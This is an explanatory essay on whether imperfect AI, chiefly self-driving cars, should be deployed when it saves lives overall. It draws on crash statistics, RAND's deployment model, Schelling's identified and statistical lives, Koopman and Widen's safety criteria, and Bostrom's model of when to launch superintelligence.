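# Deploying imperfect AI because it saves lives overall: how the argument is received and contested

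## The argument and the ideas it rests on

The net-benefit argument is that a company or government should deploy an AI system if it is likely to prevent more deaths or injuries than it causes. The argument comes up for any AI whose mistakes can kill people, including medical software and chatbots, but most of the debate so far has been about cars. Tesla put the worldwide toll of traffic at about 1.25 million deaths a year in a 2018 statement, which appears in full in Electrek's *Tesla confirms Autopilot was activated during fatal crash under investigation*. A computer does not drink or lose its temper, and if it drives even somewhat better than people do, it could save many lives, though some of its own mistakes will kill people.

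The American Prospect quoted Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying in 2022 that once you believe automation reduces injury and death, "you have a moral obligation to deploy it", even if lawsuits and blame follow. Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024) went a little further, calling it "morally indefensible" to keep the company's driver assistance (software that steers and brakes while a human remains responsible for supervising) from a wider set of customers. Jonathan Slotkin, a surgeon, compared self-driving cars to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be wrong to keep giving anyone the placebo. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* pointed out that Slotkin is also a venture capital investor.

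Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. The AI system will cause some deaths.
2. It will prevent more deaths than it causes.
3. Fewer deaths are better than more deaths.
4. So its makers should deploy it, and regulators should let them.

Hardly anyone denies premise 1, although companies often deny that the system caused a particular death. Premise 2 is a factual claim, and people dispute both the crash data and what the AI should be compared with. Musk's wording doesn't address these disputes, since he says the obligation begins when you *believe* the system saves lives. The American Prospect thought Musk's own belief was false. It wrote that, given his figures for how much people used Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, the low crash rate Tesla claimed for it "cannot possibly be true".

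Philosophers have attacked premise 3, even though it looks safe. In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek imagined having a supply of a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who could share it. He concluded that the numbers should not settle whom to help. Few people accept that conclusion, but many more doubt that every death counts the same. They may think it matters, for example, that a machine killed the victim or that the victim got nothing out of the technology. These doubts make experiments on how people value lives, and surveys on how safe they want machines to be, relevant to premise 3.

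The remaining question is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A surgeon who killed one healthy patient and gave the organs to five dying ones would also reduce the number of deaths, but almost nobody thinks the surgeon may do it. So one can accept that the AI saves more people than it kills, and that this makes the world better, and still ask whether the people it kills have a complaint and who had the authority to put them at risk. Courts, juries and regulators also mostly focus on these questions, because they have to deal with a particular death and with whoever chose to take the risk.

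Slotkin's comparison with drug trials drew an objection of this kind. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post of December 2025, set his article beside a passage from an author of a then forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence*. That author wrote that a drug company whose trial killed people could not get round the rules by saying the patients would have died of cancer anyway. The objection is weak as a point about counting, because trials do compare deaths between groups, but it is stronger as a point about procedure. Patients in a trial have agreed to take part, and somebody outside the company has the power to stop it, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to share public roads with self-driving cars.

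### Identified and statistical lives

Much of the vocabulary comes from an essay by the economist Thomas Schelling (1968), *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, which is not about machines. Schelling wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, many strangers will mail small donations to help her. But if people read in the news that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals will get worse and slightly more patients will die of preventable causes, hardly any of them will cry or donate.

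The girl is an identified life, a known person who is harmed, endangered or saved. The future patients in Massachusetts are statistical lives, because deaths among them can be expected or prevented but no one can say whose. Schelling thought that a particular person's death stirs up guilt, awe and religious feeling, most of which fades when the death is statistical. The same distinction appears in medical spending. In *Caring for Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, Moore writes that medical costs have grown mainly because of technology for treating identified patients, often with little benefit for the money, while some evidence links cheaper primary care with longer life expectancy.

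Schelling's own interest was in how to judge public spending on safety. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the history of that question to a study that the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the US Air Force, finished in 1950. The Air Force had asked for the best mix of bombs and bombers for a first strike on the Soviet Union. RAND's analysts ran more than 400,000 configurations and recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. Their model gave no weight to the crews' lives. Air Force commanders, many of whom were former pilots, were furious, and RAND's economists began to argue about how to put lives and dollars into one calculation. For years they mostly asked what a life was worth to the commander or government making the choice.

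Schelling asked "Worth to whom?" and answered that it was to the people who might die. They cannot sensibly put a price on their own certain death, but they make choices about small risks all the time. Banzhaf illustrates this change of view with a city of one million people where cleaner air cuts everyone's risk of early death by one in 500,000. The policy saves two lives in total, while making a barely noticeable difference to each resident's chances. Someone defending an AI system will usually cite the total number of lives saved, while someone asking whether it treats people fairly will want to know how it changes each person's chances.

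### Known victims and unknown beneficiaries

Before an AI system goes into service, the people it will kill and the people it will save are all statistical lives. Each person it kills becomes an identified life at the moment of the crash, with a name and a family, while the people it saves get home as usual and never learn that it saved them. Even a video of a self-driving car braking for a child does not prove that the car saved the child, since a human driver might have braked too.

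Walter Huang's death illustrates how much more is known about a person killed in a crash than about people who avoid one. Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, died on March 23, 2018, when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California (Fortune, 2018). He was a father of two on his way to work, according to ABC30's *Tesla says autopilot was on during deadly Mountain View crash* (2018). Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, was switched on. Tesla said its logs showed no hands on the wheel for the last six seconds. In the same statement, printed by Electrek, the company wrote, "No one knows about the accidents that didn't happen", and estimated that about 900,000 lives a year would be saved if all the world's cars were as safe as its own.

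That number is based on Tesla's count of one death for every 320 million miles in cars with Autopilot hardware, against one for every 86 million miles in all American vehicles, which makes its cars 3.7 times safer by that measure. Dividing the world's 1.25 million road deaths by 3.7 leaves about 340,000, a little over 900,000 fewer. This assumes that the ratio for Teslas in America would hold for every car in every country, which is a lot to assume. Even with perfect data, nobody could identify one of the people saved to appear on television alongside Huang's family.

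Defenders of the technology complain that attention to the known victim skews the public's judgment, and they have a point, but that attention is not necessarily a mistake. After Musk objected to sceptical coverage of an earlier fatal crash involving Autopilot, Jalopnik's *It's Not Vehicular Manslaughter If You Criticize Elon Musk's Self-Driving Cars* replied that reporting on the crash meant asking whether "this particular life" could have been saved if the system had worked differently, not denying that autonomous cars can save lives. A car that saves lives overall can still have a fault that needlessly killed somebody, and the fault is easier to find if people examine that crash closely.

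### One city, two outcomes

An invented city of a million residents helps define the remaining terms. Of these residents, 800,000 travel by car and would switch to robotaxis, which are taxis that drive themselves. The other 200,000 only ever walk. Human driving kills 80 riders and 20 walkers a year, so everyone has the same yearly risk of being killed, 1 in 10,000. Robotaxis then replace the human drivers, with two possible outcomes.

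| | Riders killed | Walkers killed | Total | Risk to a rider | Risk to a walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Case A | 48 | 12 | 60 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| Case B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.375 in 10,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |

Aggregation means adding up the benefits and harms to different people and comparing the sums. In case B, 50 fewer riders and 10 more walkers die, which comes to 40 fewer deaths, the same as in case A. Anyone who looks only at the sum has to be indifferent between the two cases. Yet in case B a walker's risk has gone up by half, and she does not get a ride in return. This is a risk transfer, in which the risk to one group rises while the total falls.

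Case A looks much better, since everybody's risk drops by 40 percent, but it may still kill people who would have survived under human driving. The philosopher Patrick Lin explained this in an essay for *Wired* that the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2013) reposted as *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier*. If self-driving cars halved the 32,000 American road deaths of the time, Lin wrote, the 16,000 lives saved would be a net figure, which might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 new victims who would otherwise have been fine. Computers fail in their own ways, through software bugs and misaligned sensors, and changing the timing of traffic changes who is in the wrong place. So the 60 deaths in case A may include no new victims, some, or conceivably only new victims, and the annual totals don't show which. In case B, at least ten of the dead walkers must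 be new victims, because human drivers would have killed only 20.

Lin doubted that people would accept just any trade of this kind. If the cars saved all 32,000 of the old victims but killed 31,000 new ones, the net gain would be 1,000 lives, and most of us would hesitate. He also argued in defence of such trades that today's victims are victims only by bad luck, so nobody is wronged merely because the bad luck falls on someone else. That seems right for case A, where the luck falls on everyone evenly. The defence is weaker for case B, where the city can see beforehand that walkers as a group will be worse off.

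Philosophers and economists distinguish between judging a policy ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, and judging it ex post, by what happens to each person. Ex ante, every resident has reason to welcome case A. Ex post, 60 people are dead, and some of their families may be able to say truthfully that human drivers would not have killed their relatives. In case B, walkers have a complaint even ex ante, provided they know that they are walkers. A newcomer who did not know which group she would end up in would face a risk of 0.6 in 10,000 in either case, so the ex ante judgment depends heavily on how much people know about themselves.

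All of this assumes that human driving, with its 100 deaths, is the right baseline for judging the robotaxis. But the baseline is a choice. One could use the average driver, including drunk drivers, a sober and attentive driver, or another safety measure. If lower speed limits would cut the city's deaths to 50, robotaxis that cut them to 60 would be better than doing nothing but worse than lowering the limits.

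The safety advantage that real companies report also depends on the baseline. For late 2022, Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in use. That is more than seven times better than the American average of one per 652,000 miles, but only about three and a half times better than the one per 1.40 million miles for Teslas whose drivers were not using Autopilot. Even a seemingly suitable baseline can mislead if it covers different kinds of driving. A 2018 Recode article in the AI Incident Database pointed out that people used Autopilot on highways, while the national figures Tesla cited covered every kind of road.

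### Four positions

People who have thought carefully about such cases fall roughly into four camps. The most permissive would deploy the robotaxis in both case A and case B as soon as doing so reduces total harm, because more people die if the city waits. Others agree that a positive risk balance is necessary (the automated system must cause less harm overall than the human activity it replaces) but also want further conditions met, such as a guarantee that the walkers' risk will not rise. Contractualists hold that a policy is permissible only if it can be justified to each affected person, one at a time, so they ask how the city could justify deployment to a walker in case B, and perhaps to the new victims in case A. A fourth group cares most about who decides, and holds that a company may not impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it just because its own figures are favorable.

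## The case for deploying as soon as total harm falls

People who want to deploy as soon as total harm falls argue that once an AI system does less harm than whatever it would replace, keeping it out of use is also a decision that kills people, so officials can't treat it as the safe option. In case A of the invented city, human drivers kill 100 people a year and robotaxis would kill 60, so a regulator who spends five more years collecting evidence accepts about 200 additional deaths in return for being surer. Supporters of this view can still care about the 60 people robotaxis would kill. They think the 100 people human drivers would kill matter just as much, and they see no reason to give human driving the benefit of the doubt merely because it came first.

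In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road safety regulator, asked a symposium how many more people would die while the country waited for perfect cars. More than 35,000 Americans had died on the roads the year before. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes how two of the institute's researchers tried to answer the question.

### RAND's estimate of what waiting costs

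In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared three rules for letting the public use autonomous cars. The loosest would allow them once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The others would hold them back until they were 75 or 90 percent safer, which the researchers regarded as nearly perfect.

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) sets out the simple model behind the comparison. It starts with a future in which people drive all the cars, then shifts a growing share of the miles to autonomous ones. The user chooses how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when autonomous cars arrive and how far they spread. The user also chooses whether autonomous cars make people travel more, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether improvements reach cars already on the road. The model does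 not predict any of these inputs. The lives saved in a year are roughly the deaths expected without autonomous cars, times their share of the miles, times their safety advantage. If 37,000 people would otherwise die, and cars that are half as deadly cover a tenth of all miles, 1,850 lives are saved.

The researchers ran 500 combinations of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quoted their finding that the 10 percent rule saved more lives than the stricter ones in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in every combination in the long term, often by more than half a million lives. RAND illustrated this with two scenarios.

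| | Cars go on sale when 10% safer | Cars go on sale when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| First year on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Year they are about 90% safer than today's drivers | 2035 | 2040 |
| Year they cover 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Most of the gap comes from a head start in adoption rather than from letting cars learn on the road. Suppose that adoption and safety both rise in straight lines between the dates in the table, and that without the cars 37,000 people would die every year. Then the early start saves about 780,000 lives and the late start about 400,000, close to RAND's ratio. Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 are saved before 2035, while the cars are still short of nearly perfect. The rest are saved later, when the early start has far more cars on the road and they are just as safe as the late start's. On the same simple assumptions,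 the late start could save as many lives only if the cars took over more than 80 percent of American driving within two years of going on sale.

In the long run, waiting did not save more lives than early deployment in any of the futures that Kalra and Groves tried. It could come close if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but they thought this implausible. In the short run, waiting saved more lives in a few futures. Their inputs also allow for the possibility that early deployment could do harm because comfortable self-driving cars might lead people to travel more. If a car is 10 percent safer per mile but its owner travels 15 percent more miles, expected deaths rise by 3.5 percent.

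Kalra was more worried about something that the model leaves out. A public backlash against a crash, even one involving a relatively safe car, could bring the industry to a halt and lead to "potentially the greatest loss of life over time", she told RAND. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. The full report came to the same view and recommended a "middle ground", so its authors were more cautious than their own totals. (Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND said that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the report.)

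A 10 percent rule is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how to tell when a car has met it. According to RAND's press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), earlier research had found that test driving would take decades or longer to prove a car's safety before deployment. Detecting a large safety advantage takes fewer miles than detecting a small one. A regulator might therefore ask for a margin because she can't otherwise be sure that the cars are better at all, even if she doesn't think machines should meet a higher standard.

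The forecast's dates have proved wrong. In 2020 nobody could buy a car that drove itself more safely than a person. Ordinary buyers got driver assistance, while self-driving cars arrived mostly as robotaxis in places their operators chose. The robotaxi company Waymo had covered more than 220 million miles by July 2026, according to Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's total is less than 0.01% of one year's driving.

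Waymo reports that its cars have 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers have on the same roads. If that is right and carries over to deaths, a small fleet has already reached the level that RAND called nearly perfect, a rapid improvement without widespread use that Kalra and Groves thought implausible. This weakens the case for putting mediocre cars on the road in large numbers so that they will get better, but not the case for spreading good cars quickly, which accounted for most of the lives saved in RAND's scenarios.

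### Deploying while the AI is still more dangerous

Deploying an AI system once it is safer than people is different from deploying it while it is still more dangerous, on the grounds that use will improve it. The two are easy to confuse because early deployment speeds up learning in both cases. RAND explained that driving software improves through exposure to different roads, surroundings and weather, and that small test fleets with trained safety drivers gather this experience slowly.

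The RAND scenarios support deploying only cars that are already safer than the average human driver. Kalra did ask whether to let the cars out "when they're like teenage drivers", who are worse than average, but she did not answer yes. Groves asked how to make the cars as safe as possible as quickly as possible "without sacrificing lives to get there". Deploying a more dangerous car means sacrificing some lives, at least at first, in the hope of saving more later.

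Whether that works depends on how fast the AI improves. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, and an AI doing all the driving today would kill 150. In testing, the AI's death rate falls by 5 percent a year. The city can hand over all the driving now, or wait eight years, until the AI is at least as safe as its human drivers. Once the AI is in general use, it improves at the rate in the left-hand column.

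| Yearly improvement in use | Deaths over 10 years, deploying now | Deaths over 10 years, waiting | Effect of deploying now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 669 | 979 | 310 fewer deaths |
| 10% | 977 | 989 | 12 fewer deaths |
| 5% | 1,204 | 994 | 210 more deaths |

With 20 percent improvement, the AI kills 70 more people than human drivers would have in its first two years, but later saves far more than that. With 10 percent, it kills about 116 more people over the first four years, and the lives it saves afterward barely make up for those deaths by the end of the decade. If the AI learns no more from driving in the city than from testing, the extra deaths bring no benefit.

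The result depends on how much more the AI learns in use than in testing. If it improved by 20 percent a year in both, the city would only have to wait two years, and waiting would save 70 lives. This makes the argument for deploying a more dangerous system much weaker than the one for deploying a safer system. In principle, a city with good crash data can measure whether a car is safer today. To justify deploying a more dangerous car, it needs forecasts of how quickly the car will improve in use and how quickly it would have improved without being deployed. Both forecasts will probably come from the company that wants to sell the city the cars.

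The city could also have the AI do only 5 percent of the driving in the first year, which would cause two or three extra deaths instead of 50. The AI might still learn nearly as much, since the thousandth car to pass through an intersection probably provides less new information than the first. Waymo's history suggests that an AI can learn a great deal from a small fleet, though it doesn't show how much faster the AI would have learned from a large one.

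### Slotkin and the double standard

In December 2025, Jonathan Slotkin, the surgeon who compared self-driving cars to a drug trial stopped early for benefit, told NHPR that people accept human recklessness as part of getting around but want robots to be perfect (*Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*). He said American roads kill more than 100 people every day, about a planeload, and that "if this was a disease, we would have declared war".

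The interviewer brought up Waymos that had illegally passed stopped school buses. Slotkin agreed that this was serious, but said that human drivers do the same thing hundreds of thousands of times a year out of impatience, whereas a company can correct a robot's mistake with a software update. That is an advantage, because a company can apply the lesson of one crash to every car in its fleet, while a driver who learns from a crash teaches hardly anyone else. But a fault can also be in every car at once. Slotkin wrote in his later essay that in June 2026 Waymo recalled the software on all its vehicles and suspended highway driving after several of them entered stretches of road closed for construction.

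The essay opens with a blackout in San Francisco just before Christmas 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and put out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymos treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff to confirm before proceeding. The requests came in faster than the staff could clear them, and videos of stranded cars spread online. The company later reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, and nobody was hurt. Slotkin observed that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes involving human drivers, and that those deaths did not make the news.

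The contrast is vivid but a little unfair. It compares the record of a modest fleet in one city with deaths across an entire country, and Waymo's cars could not have prevented many of those 115 deaths even if they had driven perfectly. The comparison has a gap similar to one Slotkin criticizes later in the essay, where he complains that federal crash reports on autonomous vehicles give "a numerator with no denominator" because operators don't have to report how many miles they drove.

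Slotkin is more persuasive about airbags. The first ones always inflated with high force and killed some people in low-speed crashes, most often children and small adults sitting close to the dashboard. Regulators kept airbags in cars but let manufacturers reduce the force, and most new cars had the gentler design by 1998. The example shows that a country can keep a device it knows will kill some people and save more, while treating the deaths as a defect to fix. Slotkin concludes that the people who feared airbags had identified a real danger but misjudged its size. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new device has the harder task of judging that size in advance.

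Slotkin also blames drivers' belief that they are better than average, which leads them to compare a machine with an imaginary driver. But even if he is right that people apply a double standard, that isn't a reason to change one standard rather than the other. People could become more relaxed about machines or much less tolerant of speeding and drunk driving.

His position has softened somewhat. In a *New York Times* op-ed in late 2025, he called resistance to the cars an ethical failure that was costing lives. A month later, sitting in a Waymo that had stopped behind a construction dumpster in San Francisco, he wondered whether he had been too certain. By the summer of 2026 he was arguing that safety work includes making people feel safe, because a safe car saves lives only if people ride in it. He also wanted the federal government to make every operator report crashes per mile and by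 location, and to check the figures against police and insurance records. He had already told NHPR that the right standard lay "somewhere in the middle", between the recklessness people accept from human drivers and the perfection they want from robots.

### "You're killing people"

In October 2016, while announcing that all new Teslas would have the hardware to drive themselves, Elon Musk complained about reporters who covered the few Autopilot crashes and ignored the worldwide toll of human driving. AP's *Tesla CEO* quoted him as saying that if, by writing a negative article, "you effectively dissuade people from using autonomous vehicles, you're killing people."

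This is true only if the article puts someone off a car that would have been safer, and that person then dies or kills somebody in a crash the car would have avoided. The first part was very doubtful in 2016. No reader could yet buy a car that drove itself, and Autopilot required an attentive driver. Musk's evidence was that Teslas had covered 222 million miles on Autopilot with one confirmed driver death. AP compared this with the national death rate, at which 222 million miles of ordinary driving would result in about 2.4 deaths. But that rate includes everyone who dies on the road, not only drivers. And even if Autopilot had been exactly as deadly as the average car, the chance of one death or none would have been nearly one in three. Raj Rajkumar, who led autonomous vehicle research at Carnegie Mellon University, told AP that it was too early to make such claims and called Tesla's announcement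 "marketing hype".

Musk's reasoning also applies to people who oversell the technology. If an article that scares readers away from a safe car kills people, then so does an advertisement that misleads drivers into trusting an unsafe one. A company that deploys carelessly could also provoke the backlash Kalra worries about and delay the technology by years, which no single newspaper article is likely to do.

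John D. Graham, who ran the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, made an older form of this accusation in the early 1990s, when he started to speak of "statistical murder". The *Congressional Record* for February 1995 quotes him as saying that without sound science "we squander our resources on phantom risks" while real ones go on endangering families. For example, an agency with $10 million might be able to prevent either one death by removing traces of a chemical from drinking water or 20 deaths by putting up crash barriers. If it cleans the water, 19 more people die than had to, and Graham would hold the agency responsible for those 19 deaths. In 2001 he took charge of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

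Calling these deaths murder gives statistical lives some of the emotional force that Schelling thought only identified lives had. Taken less literally, the charge holds only if the agency's critics estimated the risks correctly and the agency was free to spend the money on the better option. In 2002 the law professor Richard Parker argued that all the widely published studies behind such accusations had unacceptable flaws.

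Someone who blames a regulator for deaths because it withheld permission for self-driving cars has to prove much the same thing as someone who blames it for misspending a budget. Permission saves lives only if people then use the cars in place of more dangerous ones. If robotaxis covered 1 percent of American miles and were 90 percent less deadly than human drivers, they would prevent about 350 of the country's roughly 39,000 annual road deaths. A rule that kept them from reaching that 1 percent for a year would therefore lead to about 350 more deaths. That is a serious loss, but far smaller than the tens of thousands of deaths that people often have in mind when they talk about the harm of delay.

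Anyone who alleges statistical murder also has to show that the alternatives were worse. Slotkin's essay makes that harder by citing Helsinki, which lowered its speed limits gradually over decades and had no road deaths from July 2024 to July 2025. If failing to adopt the measure that saves the most lives is statistical murder, then cities that welcome robotaxis but leave their speed limits alone may be guilty of it too.

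### The cost of delaying advanced AI

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, made the accusation about AI as a whole. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by AI that was stopped from existing. His examples of problems AI could fix included car crashes and pandemics. But the manifesto doesn't estimate how many people a given delay would kill, or how many AI itself might kill if it arrived sooner.

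Nick Bostrom is a philosopher known for warning that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, might wipe out humanity. He still thinks it might, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Critics have compared building it to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die within months, so that refusing the operation is not safe either.

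In his simplest model, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. Without superintelligence the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy whenever

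(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97.1 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33.3 percent.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by some proportion each year, while in the meantime people go on dying at a rate of about 2.5 percent a year. It makes sense to wait as long as another year of research improves the average person's chances by more than another year of ordinary deaths reduces them. The best waiting time, t, is

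t = (1/r) × ln[ p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. When the formula gives zero or less, the best time to launch is now. If the risk today is 50 percent, it gives these results:

| Risk reduction per year | Best waiting time | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
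|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

The strangest result is in the top row, where research makes almost no progress. There, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately even with a 50 percent chance of extinction, because waiting would hardly reduce that chance and people would keep dying. Bostrom's refinements change the dates but not the general picture. In the 10 percent case, discounting future years by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years, and adding a moderate aversion to risk raises it to 8.4.

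In a more elaborate version, the rate of safety progress varies. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until the system is built, and then they can examine the system itself. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest between that point and wide release. His advice, so far as he gives any, is therefore to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or a small number of years before full deployment. Kalra and Groves, by contrast, expected cars to improve most through general use. Engineers can learn from a car crash, but the argument for deploying a dangerous car so that it will improve does not extend to a system that might kill everybody the first time, because nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

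Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. For instance, development might move underground or into the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Clark (2026) summarized the paper less carefully in the newsletter *Import AI 445*, introducing it with the line "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". The paper's main conclusion is that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. Bostrom calls this "clear" in the version on his website, but "plausible" in the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted to the forum LessWrong.

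Most of the published criticism is about who the model includes. It covers only people alive now, so it gives no weight to the loss of future generations. Bostrom says so openly and leaves the wider question for later work. He also mentions his 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if one counts future people and the delay makes extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom still accused Bostrom of setting himself up to argue for speed and then, when challenged, to retreat to the claim that he had only been exploring one perspective. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader similarly complained that a reasonable paper would have put its most important assumptions up front. Someone replied by asking whether they could be more up front than in the title, which ends with "for Existing People",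 and added that governments usually care about a far narrower group than everyone alive.

An earlier and simpler model, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational, and he noted that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to gamble more. Bostrom's limits are far higher because he counts everyone's ordinary death among the costs of waiting.

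Even among people alive today, interests conflict in ways that an average doesn't show. If a successful launch added 20 years to every life, someone with five years left would gain life expectancy at any risk of immediate death below 80 percent, while for someone with 60 years left the limit would be 25 percent. A launch with a 50 percent risk would raise the older person's life expectancy from 5 years to 12.5 but cut the younger person's from 60 to 40. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than other people. He argues that giving extra weight to those who are worst off would usually make the best launch date earlier.

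Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in the model could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. In that case, killing 96 percent of people for certain so that the other 4 percent could live for 1,400 years would count as an improvement, since it raises the average from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would accept that bargain, even though choosing the survivors by a fair lottery would raise everyone's life expectancy beforehand, exactly as in a gamble with the whole species. Anyone who rejects the bargain must think that something matters besides each individual's expected years of life.

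Haggstrom also objected that most people don't want what the model assumes they want. He guessed that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe she would accept in return for living to 1,000, would name a figure well below 1 percent. He had no survey to support this, but Bostrom himself observes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. One could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought it through. Haggstrom called this paternalism and said he did not favor it when it meant taking a 95 percent risk of killing everyone to give people very long lives.

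The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a heart patient can refuse the operation and nobody else dies if it fails. Haggstrom complained that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He conceded that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, and asked instead that a solid majority of the world's population consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

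## The case for requiring more than a lower total

Many people who work on self-driving car safety think a car must do more than reduce total harm before the public can use it. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, of the University of Miami's law school, make the fullest case for this view in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). Besides a positive risk balance, they require that the cars not shift risk onto vulnerable people, drive negligently or keep having the same kind of avoidable crash, and that their makers follow the industry's own safety standards. Koopman's later essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, adds further conditions, including that robotaxis should not make travel as a whole more dangerous by drawing people away from buses and trains, which are safer than cars.

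### Who the victims are

In his essay, Koopman imagines that every car in the United States becomes autonomous overnight and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked crosswalks in school zones, each hit by a car that was speeding and had just run a red light. Koopman expects that headlines about "lawbreaking robotaxis" would overshadow any about the 30,000 lives saved, and he thinks the public would have good reason to react that way. Human drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians of all ages in 2022, so walking to school would be far more dangerous than it is now.

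The example combines several objections, because the victims are children, the cars are breaking the law and the crashes all have the same cause. It supports fixing the cars more than it supports refusing them. If the repair took a month and human drivers took over in the meantime, about 3,300 people would die that month instead of about 800. Keeping the cars out of school zones until engineers had fixed the fault would do much less harm than withdrawing them, and would prevent nearly all of the deaths. Koopman is mostly predicting what the public will accept, which is not always what it should accept.

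He offers a less extreme case in which total deaths still fall by a lot and robotaxi riders face no risk, but the risk triples for pedestrians, who are too poor to ride. There may be no single fault to fix in this case, and the objection is that one group gets the benefit while another is in more danger. Koopman and Widen would allow no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups, in which they include children, road workers, cyclists and people with darker skin. They also see a transfer of risk when a company deploys a car that is still more dangerous than human drivers, because today's road users bear extra risk so that the software will be safer for later ones.

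It can be hard to tell whether a transfer has taken place. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen point out that San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents with robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. But they add that the Tenderloin has some of the busiest emergency services in the country, so robotaxis would get in the way of more fire trucks there even if they drove the same way they do elsewhere.

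### Negligence and avoidable crashes

A driver is legally negligent if she takes less care than a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. Koopman and Widen want to apply that standard to computer drivers in each crash, with the manufacturer liable for the computer's negligence. Somebody who saves a thousand lives, they wrote, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A woman who runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, for example, cannot defend herself by pointing to 40 years of safe driving.

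Under the reasonable-driver standard, a car with an excellent record can still be negligent, because computers make some mistakes that people hardly ever make. Suppose a car avoids ten crashes that no human could have avoided, then causes one that any attentive human would have avoided. It is safer overall than an attentive human, but it was negligent in that one crash. The car can stay on the road while the manufacturer pays the victim, which gives the company a reason to fix the fault however good the car's average is.

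Koopman and Widen don't want companies to use legal fault to excuse crashes either. They describe a robotaxi that turned left at night across the path of a speeding car because it predicted that the other car would have to slow down and turn off. The other car kept going, the robotaxi stopped in its lane, and they collided. A sensible driver would have waited a few seconds for the other car to pass, but the company argued that the crash should not count against its safety record because the speeding driver was more to blame. In another of their examples, human drivers run into the back of robotaxis twice as often as into other cars, and the robotaxi is never at fault. They conclude that robotaxis should have both fewer crashes overall and fewer at-fault crashes than human drivers.

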